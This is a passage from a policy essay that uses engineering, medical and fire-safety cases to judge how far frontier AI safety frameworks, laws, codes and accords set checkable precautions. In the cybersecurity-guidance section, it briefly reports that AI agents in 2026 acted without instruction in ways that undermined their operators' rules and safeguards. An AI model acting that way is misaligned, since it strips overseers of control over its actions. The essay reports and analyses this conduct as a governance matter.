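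"Knowledge gap" fairly describes the lack of a better joint, but not the decision to standardise the old one. Testing a joint at the size builders meant to use was a known precaution. Researchers had warned in 1969 and 1972 against extrapolating from their results, and the developers of the 47-storey tower had helped pay for tests of their own, though only on half-size models. The code's writers could have limited the approval to tested sizes but did not. FEMA divides the responsibility among everyone who endorsed these frames, including the researchers. An engineer who followed the code in 1990 bears very little of it, because nearly everyone she could have asked would have recommended the same joint.

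The programme's criteria were not yet codified when SAC published them in 2000. SAC had consulted widely but held no formal consensus vote, and it told users so. If an adoption failure required a codified standard, a designer who ignored the criteria that year could not have been responsible for one, even though the evidence for them was much better than the evidence behind the 1988 rule.

### A drug on the list of safe practices

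Beta-blockers slow the heart and lower blood pressure. Surgery strains the heart, and in 1973 doctors began to suggest that the drugs might protect patients during operations on other parts of the body. *Quantity Over Quality*, an article about measures of hospital quality, traces how the idea became a standard. In 1999 a Dutch team led by Don Poldermans published DECREASE I, a randomised trial that the team had stopped early because it found such a large gain in survival among patients on the drug.

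A 2001 report by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality rated beta-blockers second among practices for preventing surgical deaths, according to *A nationwide observational cohort study of the relationship between beta-blockade and survival*. The National Quality Forum put them on its list of 30 safe practices, and a national programme to improve surgery made their use a measure of quality.

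Three randomised trials from 2005 and 2006 did not confirm the benefit in patients at low or intermediate risk, and patients on the drug more often had a slow heartbeat or low blood pressure, as the *3rd Guideline for Perioperative Cardiovascular Evaluation of the Brazilian Society of Cardiology* notes. A review of studies up to October 2005 found no fall in heart attacks or deaths. In 2007 the two main American heart organisations nevertheless recommended the drugs for non-cardiac surgery. *Addressing the Global Burden of Trauma in Major Surgery* attributes the recommendation to retrospective analyses and two small trials.

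The POISE trial, published in 2008, randomly assigned 8,351 patients to the beta-blocker metoprolol or a placebo. Patients on the drug had fewer heart attacks but more strokes and deaths. Three years later Poldermans's hospital in Rotterdam dismissed him for breaches of research integrity, and its investigators found serious problems with the data in several DECREASE trials. He said his mistakes were unintentional.

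Bouri and colleagues (2014) left out the DECREASE trials and pooled the nine others that they considered secure, with 10,529 patients in total. Starting a beta-blocker before surgery raised the risk of death within 30 days by 27%. The evidence was not overwhelming, because chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 25 if the drug made no difference to deaths, and because POISE supplied most of the patients.

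*Beta-blocker efficacy across different cardiovascular indications*, a review of earlier meta-analyses, also found higher mortality in those with a low risk of bias. It cites estimates that treatment prevents one heart attack for every 72 patients, but causes one death for every 214 and one stroke for every 352. For every 1,000 patients treated, that is about 14 fewer heart attacks, five more deaths and three more strokes.

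Some researchers still think that beta-blockers help certain patients. The cohort study, a retrospective look at hip-fracture surgery patients in one country, found fewer deaths among those taking the drugs, but doctors had not assigned them randomly, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. A larger retrospective study of more than 780,000 patients found lower mortality with the drugs only in high-risk patients. Critics of POISE also argue that its doctors gave too high a dose too soon before the operation. The trials are therefore evidence against routinely starting beta-blockers just before surgery, but they provide less evidence about patients who already take them.

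Suppose that in 2007 a hospital did not start a beta-blocker before a patient's hip operation, and the patient died of a heart attack. By the guideline, this would be an adoption failure. The drug did make heart attacks less likely, so it fits the definition of a precaution if heart attacks are the only harm counted. But if the trials are right, more patients would have died at a hospital that gave the drug to every such patient. Evidence of effectiveness has to include the harm that a precaution does. Otherwise investigators will find adoption failures where doctors sensibly withheld a precaution that does more harm than good.

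The guideline would mislead in the opposite direction if the hospital had given the drug and the patient had died of a stroke. Someone checking for omissions would see that the doctors had followed the guideline, and might never question the guideline itself. Before POISE, this death would probably have been due to a knowledge gap, because nobody had good evidence that the harms outweighed the benefits. Afterwards, not starting the drug routinely was a known precaution, but the American agency dropped its general recommendation only in 2013. Surgeons got their official recommendation before the evidence was good enough, whereas American obstetricians got an official statement on steroids before preterm birth years after it was.

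### Cladding at Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire in Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in west London, spread to the outside wall, climbed to the roof within about half an hour, and killed 72 people. During a refurbishment finished the year before, contractors had covered the tower with plastic foam insulation and thin aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, which burns readily. The public inquiry's first report, in 2019, identified the panels as the main reason the fire spread so fast.

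The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) sets out the law on external walls at length to explain the decisions made about the refurbishment. The binding building regulations required external walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire", given the building's height, use and position. Approved Document B, the official guidance, described ways of meeting that requirement. A builder did not have to use them, and using them did not guarantee compliance, although a court could take into account whether the builder had done so.

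For tall buildings, the guidance recommended that the outer surface be rated Class 0, and that insulation and "filler material" in the wall be of limited combustibility. Alternatively, the whole wall system could pass a large-scale fire test. The Class 0 rating was based on small tests, mainly of the surface. An aluminium skin can protect a plastic core in a small test but not in a large fire. A certificate for the panels described their surface as Class 0.

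An architect who read the guidance as asking for a Class 0 surface could have concluded that the panels complied. After the fire, the government said the panels had never complied because their core counted as filler. Many people in the industry had not read the paragraph on filler that way, because its heading referred to insulation. The foam more clearly failed to comply, because it was not of limited combustibility and nobody had put the tower's actual wall through the large-scale test. But the panels contributed more to the disaster than the foam did.

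The inquiry's 2019 report avoided the problem by applying the regulation itself. It concluded that the walls did not adequately resist the spread of fire and had actively promoted it. That conclusion is hard to dispute, but before the fire it would have been more difficult to reach from the word "adequately" without testing the wall.

Someone using the guidance as the test would therefore have called the panels' part in the disaster a knowledge gap if they read one paragraph as allowing the panels, and an adoption failure if they read it as forbidding them. The evidence outside the guidance points much more clearly to an adoption failure. In 2001, a wall with panels of this kind burned violently in tests for the government, but the department responsible did not publish the results. In 2009, a fire at Lakanal House, another London block, killed six people, and four years later the coroner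 asked the government to make its guidance on external fire spread clearer. The government had still not finished its review when Grenfell Tower burned.

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report found that the government had received warnings about combustible cladding, and that by 2016 the responsible department was well aware of the risks and had not acted. The precaution was to keep combustible panels off tall buildings, and panels with less combustible cores were on sale. So the disaster was an adoption failure, whichever reading of the guidance was correct.

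The label applies more to some of those involved than to others. The inquiry found that the manufacturer had deliberately concealed from the market how dangerous its panels could be in the form the contractors used. Anyone who relied on the certificate had a partial excuse that the manufacturer and the department did not. The inquiry still criticised the architects, fire consultants and contractors, whose jobs included asking how the wall would behave in a fire. In 2018 the government banned combustible materials in the external walls of new high-rise flats in England. Checking whether a wall contains combustible materials is much easier than checking whether it is adequate.

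### Five questions in place of one

Part of the precondition claim survives. A clear code written before an accident still helps investigators to avoid hindsight, courts to punish fairly and researchers to count omissions. But it cannot establish whether a precaution works, and the lack of a code cannot establish that nobody knew of one. An investigator will usually learn more by replacing the question "did a code require this?" with five others:

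1. Had anyone recognised the hazard before the event?
2. Was there evidence that the precaution reduced harm, in a setting like this one and after counting any harm it caused?
3. Could this actor have known of the precaution and afforded it?
4. Was it specific enough for someone else to check whether the actor had applied it?
5. Did competent people who had examined the evidence agree on it?

The answers are matters of degree, and some count more than others. If there was no evidence that a precaution worked, nobody knew of a working precaution, and agreement cannot make up for that. In 2007, beta-blockers before surgery would have done well on every question except evidence of effectiveness. An actor who could not have known of a precaution or paid for it did not fail to adopt it, though someone else may have. For example, a villager is not responsible for the lack of drugs at a clinic if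 the health ministry did not buy any.

How specific a precaution was mostly affects what an investigator can prove. "Take more care with fire" may be good advice, but nobody can show that a builder ignored it. Agreement about a precaution helps to show that people knew it worked. It also matters a great deal for blame, because it is harsh to punish someone for taking one side of an honest dispute. But a failure can be an adoption failure without agreement, since a few people can know something that most of their colleagues wrongly reject.

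A good code answers several of these questions at once. The standards that followed the Northridge research exist because engineers had recognised that the joints could fracture. They describe each approved joint in enough detail for an inspector to measure it, tie it to test results and set limits on its use. A committee agreed on them, and any designer can obtain them. If a designer exceeded those limits, an investigator would have little left to establish except whether this had caused the harm. The 1988 code was also specific, agreed and widely available, but it approved the joint at sizes that nobody had tested.

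The ValuJet fire shows how the questions apply when no code supports the investigator. The NTSB had asked for smoke detectors and extinguishing systems together, and the FAA turned both down in August 1993, but the answers differ for the two precautions.

| Question, as of August 1993 | Smoke detectors | Extinguishing systems |
|---|---|---|
| Had anyone recognised the hazard? | Yes, after a fire in such a hold in 1988 | Yes, after the same fire |
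| Was there evidence of effectiveness? | Good, because other holds already had them and they only had to give a warning | Good for ordinary fires, doubtful for fires fed by chemicals that release oxygen |
| Could the FAA have known of it and afforded it? | It knew. Whether the benefits justified the cost was in dispute | The same, and the FAA's estimate of over $350 million covered both |
| Was it specific enough to check? | Yes | Yes, since the rules for other holds provided a model |
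| Did competent people agree? | No, the NTSB and the FAA disagreed | No, and the NTSB itself later had some doubts |

The evidence supports calling the missing detectors an adoption failure, but the case for extinguishers is weaker.

The two agencies disagreed about cost and about fires fed by oxidisers, but neither doubted that a smoke detector detects smoke. Their dispute therefore casts little doubt on whether people knew of a working precaution, though it does make it harder to say that the FAA should obviously have required one. An investigator needs to find out what the experts disagreed about as well as whether they disagreed, and it would be a mistake to treat the lack of agreement as one vote against four.

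## What has been written down for frontier AI

Anyone investigating a frontier AI accident in December 2026 would find many documents to compare the developer's conduct with. AI companies have published safety policies, California and the European Union have passed laws, and presidents and chief executives have signed joint declarations. Hardly any of these documents existed before September 2023.

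Under the precondition claim, the existence of a document is not enough. Most frontier AI documents have some of the five features of the established codes, but they tend to have either broad agreement or exact requirements, rarely both.

### Company safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it tests its models for severe risks and what safeguards it applies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company published one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies, and four more joined later. Twelve had done so by the end of 2025, when METR updated its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

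A typical framework starts from a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The company sets a capability threshold, the level at which that ability would make the risk severe, and tests how close its models are to it. When a model reaches the threshold, the company must have stronger safeguards ready. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who steals them can run the model. Others stop users from getting dangerous help. If the safeguards are not ready, many companies have promised to hold back the release, and some have promised to stop development.

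METR found nine elements that recur in these policies, though not in all of them.

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Oversight inside or outside the company | 12 |
| A plan for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for holding back a release | 9 |
| When and how often to test | 9 |
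| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that brings out a model's full abilities | 7 |

The last element in the table is especially important because a company that tests carelessly may never find out that its model has passed a threshold, and then none of the other promises takes effect.

Companies also define their thresholds differently. OpenAI treats a model's biological capability as high if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares the model with a world that has no generative AI, and considers whether it would add to the expected harm on a severe scale. Meta counts only what frontier AI would "uniquely enable". If a new model gave a novice advice that free chatbots had been giving for two years, the advice would count towards the first two thresholds but might not count towards Meta's.

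Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft do, however, all describe a serious level of risk in terms of helping people with basic scientific training make a known weapon. All three would probably object to releasing a model without safeguards if it could guide a chemistry graduate through the whole process. As with the two mammogram guidelines, the companies can agree on a clear case without having agreed on a text.

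Some of the wording is too loose for anyone to check compliance. xAI's framework sets out thresholds, metrics and procedures that the company "may utilize", so it could use none of them without breaching the framework. The frameworks also cover different dangers. Cohere's covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, while Google DeepMind's includes misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend.

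A company can also rewrite its framework whenever it likes. METR's count of eight policies with conditions for halting development includes Anthropic's version 2.2. In February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0, which Semafor reported had dropped the pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic did not need any other company's approval for the change, and no procedure required it to answer objections first.

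As evidence, the companies' frameworks are a lot like the Hartford insurance company's internal specification for boiler steel. METR's list shows what the companies have in common, so it is closer to a written record of custom than to a standard.

### State laws that require a plan

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) made these voluntary policies a legal duty in January 2026. It applies to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for their frontier models. The framework must describe how the developer approaches capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and risks from using its own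 models internally, among other subjects.

The first subject on that list is how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The legislature did not define the last phrase. There may be few such practices if "consensus" means what it means to ANSI, but if it means whatever most large developers do, METR's list is an obvious place to start. Either way, the developer must describe its approach, but the law does not name a practice it must adopt.

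Suppose one company's framework promises a test by outside biologists before every release, and another's promises a test by its own staff. Both release a model without an outside test, and each model helps a user with a toxin, a problem that outside biologists would probably have noticed. The first company has broken California's SB 53 and could face a penalty of up to $1 million, while the second has kept its promise. Both skipped the same precaution, so a breach of SB 53 is a poor test of whether there was an adoption failure. The risk of a penalty might also lead companies to promise less.

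*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the evidence dilemma that legislators faced. If governments act too early, they may entrench policies that don't work, and if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. The 1988 building code, with its untested welded joints, is an example of the first danger. SB 53 therefore leaves the choice of precautions to the companies, which have most of the technical expertise, but makes them disclose the evidence behind their choices and enables public bodies to check their claims.

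Some of SB 53's requirements are as exact as those in a building code. A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reporting harm or danger helps others respond and learn, but it does less to prevent the first accident.

Singer and colleagues trace similar laws in New York and Illinois to SB 53. New York's RAISE Act also makes large developers publish their safety plans and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. Its main duties begin on 1 January 2027, so an investigator could not apply them to anything a company did in 2026. Illinois followed with SB 315, which takes the same general approach.

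### The European code

The European Union's AI Act imposes special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models using standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

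The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act's wording is about as general as the English rule that walls must "adequately resist the spread of fire". As in England, the detail is in a separate, voluntary document. Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice over several rounds, with comments from about a thousand participants, and published it in July 2025. The Commission and representatives of the member states then accepted it as an adequate way to show compliance. A developer that does not sign the Code must show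 by other means that it complies with the Act.

By August 2025 the code's signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act, and no leading Chinese developer had signed. Because Meta objected, as boiler makers once objected to limits on steam pressure, the code may lack the consensus that the ISO definition requires. It has a stronger claim to be a codified standard if a public procedure is enough, as with airworthiness rules.

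The Safety and Security chapter is more specific than SB 53 about precautions. It sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to ten days for a death. It lists security measures, such as multi-factor authentication and a register of every device that holds the model's weights, although a signatory may use others that achieve the same objectives. For the model's behaviour, it gives examples of measures to choose from, including filtering the training data, monitoring what users ask, and giving access in stages.

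It is much less exact about how much risk is acceptable. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reproduces a measure under which each signatory defines its own risk tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. An official can check whether a company has defined such tiers, but has much less basis for judging whether they are set at the right level. Aircraft makers also have some freedom in how they show that a design is safe, but the FAA's guidance gives them a figure to aim for, while a frontier AI developer has to propose both the figure and the method.

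The code also relies heavily on the term "state of the art", which it defines as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, going beyond best practice. Best practice means the methods that developers of such models accept as the best for assessing and reducing systemic risks at a given time. A company that did everything its competitors did could therefore still fall short, like the tug owners who had no working radios.

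This keeps the code from going out of date, but an investigator cannot tell from the text alone what the state of the art was on a given day. She would have to work it out from research papers, other companies' practices and expert witnesses. According to the precondition claim, codified practice makes such evidence unnecessary, but this code depends on it.

### Formal standards, finished and planned

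ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, has the strongest formal standing of any document here. National standards bodies approved it through the usual international consensus procedure, and companies can hire independent auditors to certify that they comply. Anthropic and Microsoft are among those certified.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for managing AI within an organisation. The organisation must have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, and correct its failures. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation may leave one out if it justifies the omission. An auditor can check all of this, but a recruitment agency that screens job applications could earn the same certificate as a frontier developer. The standard does not specify which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release or how well a developer should protect the model's weights.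 A company could therefore comply fully and still lack the precautions needed to prevent a severe accident.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the AI Act. Once the Commission has accepted such a standard and published a reference to it, anyone who follows it is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The bodies decided that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for this purpose, partly because it centres on risks to the organisation, whereas the Act aims to protect people's health, safety and rights. They missed their first deadline, in 2025, and the first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment that October. The delay was one reason the EU postponed the duties covered by the standards to December 2027 at the earliest.

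This work will have little effect on frontier models even when the bodies finish it, because it covers uses of AI that the Act classes as high-risk, such as recruitment and education. The Code of Practice remains the main European document for the most capable general-purpose models.

On 15 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create a standards body for frontier AI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which relied on unnamed sources, reported that the launch was hoped for by the end of 2026 or early 2027. The body's tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It does not appear to have launched by early December 2026.

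The standards body described in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The founders have not decided what it could do to a company that ignored it. Their model is FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. But FINRA answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which has to approve most of its rules. The AI companies first wanted federal oversight too, but a draft executive order did not win enough support in the Trump administration, and they went ahead without that oversight.

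If the authority does start work, much will depend on who sits on its committees. A committee made up of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would fail ANSI's balance requirement, just as the boiler makers' association that adopted the Hartford Standards would have.

### Accords and declarations

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and Trump called it morally binding.

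Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out four layers of oversight. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical threats, and makes sure they do not get into computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that these controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator then checks them again. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

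This is a reasonable structure for finding out whether precautions are working, but the accord leaves most of the precautions to be decided later. It does not appoint a common auditor or specify a method of testing, and the companies are to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the year, and to have "minimum internal standards" by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. An investigator could check whether a company had met those dates, but not yet whether it had followed the standards, and even in February each company may have its own standards.

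The Paris call followed on 9 November. The French presidency published it in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch government published it with a list of signatories in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The list has nine countries, including France, Britain, Japan and Canada, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the White House accord and the Paris call.

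One promise in the call comes close to naming a precaution. The developers commit to having mechanisms that can shut down the models under their control, including during training and internal use. An inspector could establish whether such a mechanism exists, but would find it harder to judge whether it was good enough, because the text does not specify how fast it must work, who may use it or how often the company must test it.

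Other promises are looser. Developers will support testing by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing practices and arrangements. A company that had never let outsiders test its models could argue that it was keeping this promise. The signatories also commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, so the strength of that commitment depends on whether such standards exist. They plan to develop a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and a public repository of test protocols and results.

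Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticized the call for weak enforcement. The criticism is fair, but the main obstacle to measuring adoption is that, for most of the call, two informed people could easily disagree about whether a company had complied. Clinical guidelines are weakly enforced too, but researchers can still count how often doctors depart from them.

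The Dumfries House Principles for AI are the vaguest of these documents and among the newest. King Charles III held a reception at Buckingham Palace on 4 December for their launch, attended by executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) quotes one principle, that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". Nearly everyone could agree to that, but after an accident the parties would argue about which harms were foreseeable and what share of responsibility was proportionate. The drafters did not intend the principles to shape future regulation.

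A more detailed document may be kept private. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that in August 2026 the American government was not publishing its rulebook for frontier models, which displeased smaller AI companies. A company that has received such rules can follow them, but a small developer that has never seen them can't, and outsiders can't check whether anyone does.

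### Guidance borrowed from cybersecurity

On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train and evaluate AI models. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site that covers the federal government, the practices are meant to address AI agents that act without instruction in ways that undermine the rules or safeguards their operators have set. Such incidents happened several times in 2026.

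The practices draw on NIST's general guide to responding to computer security incidents (Special Publication 800-61), its Cybersecurity Framework, which many organisations already use, and its experience of testing frontier models. Members of a consortium that NIST runs commented on the text, but nobody held a formal ballot of the kind ANSI requires.

Responding to network intrusions is the clearest case of frontier AI inheriting established practice. Organisations were preparing for break-ins, logging activity and isolating affected machines long before anyone built an AI agent, so even a developer that had never heard of any AI standard could not plausibly claim that nobody knew how to respond to an intruder.

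But the older guidance assumes familiar kinds of attackers and software. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026, with more than 400 participants, and announced a report on it in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* quotes the report's warning that response cycles designed for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI systems. Participants worried that an automated attack or a failing agent might move faster than the people trying to stop it.

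NIST therefore plans to revise its guide. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The second part will need its own evidence, as the use of steroids in small clinics did. Isolating a compromised machine is a sound precaution against a human hacker, and probably against an AI agent too, but it still has to be tested against agents that can act within seconds.

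### How a voluntary document acquires legal force

A company that ignores a voluntary document breaks no law by doing so. The document may still matter if somebody sues.

Suppose criminals use an AI model to disable a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer for negligence. The developer had signed the Paris call but had never built a way to shut the model down, so the attack continued for two days. The court has to decide whether the developer took reasonable care. The hospital's lawyer can use the call as evidence that, before the attack, the developer had recognised the hazard and accepted that being able to shut a model down was a sensible precaution. Expert witnesses can describe what other developers had built and what it cost. The lawyer would also have to show that a shutdown would have reduced the damage.

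The developer's own safety framework could also count against it, as the engineering firm's internal procedures did in the Hyatt Regency case. A framework that promised a test before release would be evidence against a company that skipped the test.

Developers can also use these documents in their defence. A developer that followed the NIST practices and held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could argue that it had done what careful companies do. A court would probably give that argument some weight but would not have to treat it as conclusive, because the reasoning in the tug case also applies to software companies. That reasoning is especially strong where the companies wrote the standard themselves.

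Companies have an incentive to avoid signing specific promises, because future claimants can use them against the company. If a company has signed nothing, claimants have to rely on what its competitors did. Lawyers may therefore prefer phrases like "where appropriate". But once most developers have promised a precaution in writing, the rest will find it hard to dismiss as unreasonable.

Lawmakers and regulators can also give a voluntary document legal force directly, as Massachusetts did with the ASME boiler code. Under a Texas AI law in force since January 2026, a company can defend itself in part by showing that it substantially complies with NIST's risk management framework for generative AI or another recognised framework. The European Commission must consider a developer's commitments under the Code of Practice when it sets a fine. The US Federal Trade Commission can treat a company's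 broken public promise as deception of consumers, even if the promise was voluntary.

None of these routes applies retroactively. A document published in November 2026 is poor evidence of what a developer should have done in March of that year, although a lawyer can try to prove separately that the knowledge behind it is older.

### The documents against the five features

ISO/IEC 42001 meets the definition of codified consensus practice, but it is a standard for managing an organisation. The European code meets the definition for a few precautions, such as reporting incidents by a deadline and protecting model weights, if its drafting procedure counts as recognised despite Meta's refusal to sign. The field has many promises but no common rule for the decisions most likely to matter in a severe accident, such as how dangerous a model must be before a company holds it back and how well its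 safeguards must work.

| Document | Written in advance | Agreed by a recognised procedure | Specific enough to check | Addressed to someone | Backed by evidence of effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | Since 2023, but a company can rewrite its own | No, each company decides alone | Partly, and it varies by company | Yes, to the company itself | Varies, with no common rating |
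| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Yes, as a law, though it leaves the precautions to companies | Yes for publishing and reporting, no for most precautions | Yes, mainly to large developers | Companies supply their own |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | RAISE mostly from January 2027 | Yes, as laws of the same kind | Much like SB 53 | Yes, to large developers | Much like SB 53 |
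| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Since July 2025 | Mostly, through open drafting, though Meta refused to sign | Yes for incident deadlines and much of security, less for acceptable risk | Yes, to signatories | Not rated, and developers must justify their choices |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Since December 2023 | Yes | Yes, for management processes | Yes, to any organisation that adopts it | Not rated |
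| European harmonised standards | Late, and not aimed at frontier models | Yes, once complete | Intended to be | Yes, to providers of high-risk systems | Not yet clear |
| White House accord | Since September 2026, with details due by January 2027 | No, the president and six companies signed it | Yes for having an auditor and a board committee, not yet for the controls | Yes, to the signatories | None given |
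| Paris call | Since November 2026 | No, nine countries and nine companies signed it | Mostly not | Yes, to the signatories | None given |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Since October 2026 | Partly, with comments from a consortium | Partly | Yes, to developers that train and test models | Borrowed from cybersecurity and NIST's own tests |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | No, not launched | Not yet known | Not yet known | Not yet known | Not yet known |

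## How far experts agree on AI safety measures, and whether the measures work

A field can know how to prevent a harm for years before anyone puts the precaution into a standard, as obstetricians did with steroids before preterm birth. The gaps in the frontier AI documents may therefore exist because standards bodies have been slow to write down what experts already know developers should do. Or experts may still be unsure, in which case there would be little to put in a standard yet.

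### Thirty-nine open problems

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), by 29 researchers led from the University of Oxford, sorts the field's unsolved problems in a way that helps to separate these explanations. It starts from the stages that international standards set out for managing any risk. A ladder maker with a new design, for example, would first decide how much risk is acceptable (planning) and list what could go wrong, such as a rung snapping (identification). The maker would then estimate how often that would happen and how badly it would hurt people (analysis), compare the estimate with the acceptable limit (evaluation), and strengthen the rungs if the estimate was too high (mitigation).

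For each stage, the researchers reviewed the literature, compared established standards with what AI developers do, and listed the questions that remained. They sorted these questions into three groups. The first covers questions that lack a scientific or technical consensus. The second covers questions that arise because frontier AI practice departs from established risk management, or because frontier AI strains it. The third covers shortcomings in implementation, where experts agree on what to do and their view fits the established standards, but people do it badly or not at all.

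The labels cover 39 questions.

| Stage | Lack of consensus | Conflict with established risk management | Poor implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Identification | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Analysis | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Evaluation | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Mitigation | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 19 | 12 |

Most of the questions without a consensus are about analysis, the stage at which developers try to measure risk. These counts are only a rough guide, because Ziosi and colleagues did not try to list every problem. They warn that an area with few questions may be one that nobody understands well enough to ask about. The labels are also judgments, some of which another group could reasonably have made differently.

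Machine unlearning is one safety measure on which experts have not reached consensus. A developer tries to remove a dangerous ability, such as skill at cyberattacks, from a trained model. Existing techniques suppress the ability in most situations, but a determined user can bring it back with the right prompts or further training, and nobody has shown how to make the removal last.

Expert disagreement about whether a safety measure works often points to a knowledge gap. If a developer used the best available unlearning technique and an attacker still recovered the ability it was meant to remove, no better version of that precaution was available. But a lack of consensus does not prove a knowledge gap, because a few experts may already know something that the rest reject, as happened with welded steel joints before the Northridge earthquake.

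The largest group, with 19 questions, is the hardest to classify. Safety regulators in older industries usually express acceptable risk as a probability of harm. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. AI companies mostly set capability thresholds instead. The risk from a model that can explain how to make a poison also depends on who can use the model, how well its safeguards work and how many people want to poison someone.

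Some companies look only at marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. European transport regulators similarly require a new system to be no more dangerous than the best existing one. But some AI companies use their competitors' models as the baseline. If each of ten successive releases made a type of attack 5% more likely than the release before, no company would report much of a change, but the attack would become over 60% more likely.

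Conflicts like these could mean that AI companies are neglecting a practice that would work, which would make a resulting harm an adoption failure. They could also mean that the practice doesn't transfer, as steroid treatment did not transfer from well-equipped hospitals to village clinics. The risk of harm probably comes partly from each. Risk modellers can estimate how much AI help lowers the cost of a cyberattack because there have been many cyberattacks, but nobody has comparable data on people losing control of an AI system.

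Poor implementation comes closest to adoption failure. For example, companies often use their newest models internally before releasing them. Some researchers think companies may largely lack internal rules for deciding when this is safe, and suggest borrowing from laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens and from nuclear research. Outside assessment is another example. In many early audits that companies described as external, the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope, and may have been able to block publication of a bad result. Auditors in other fields would recognise this problem. Proposed remedies include pooled funding, regular rotation of assessors and a legal right to publish.

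An adoption failure requires both a working precaution and a harm, so it would still be a mistake to count twelve of them. Two of the twelve questions are how to design categories of AI systems that companies cannot game and how to involve affected people meaningfully in planning. Experts agree on these aims, but nobody seems to have a working precaution ready to apply. The harm may also be missing, since a company's weak audit may not yet have led to an accident.

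### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

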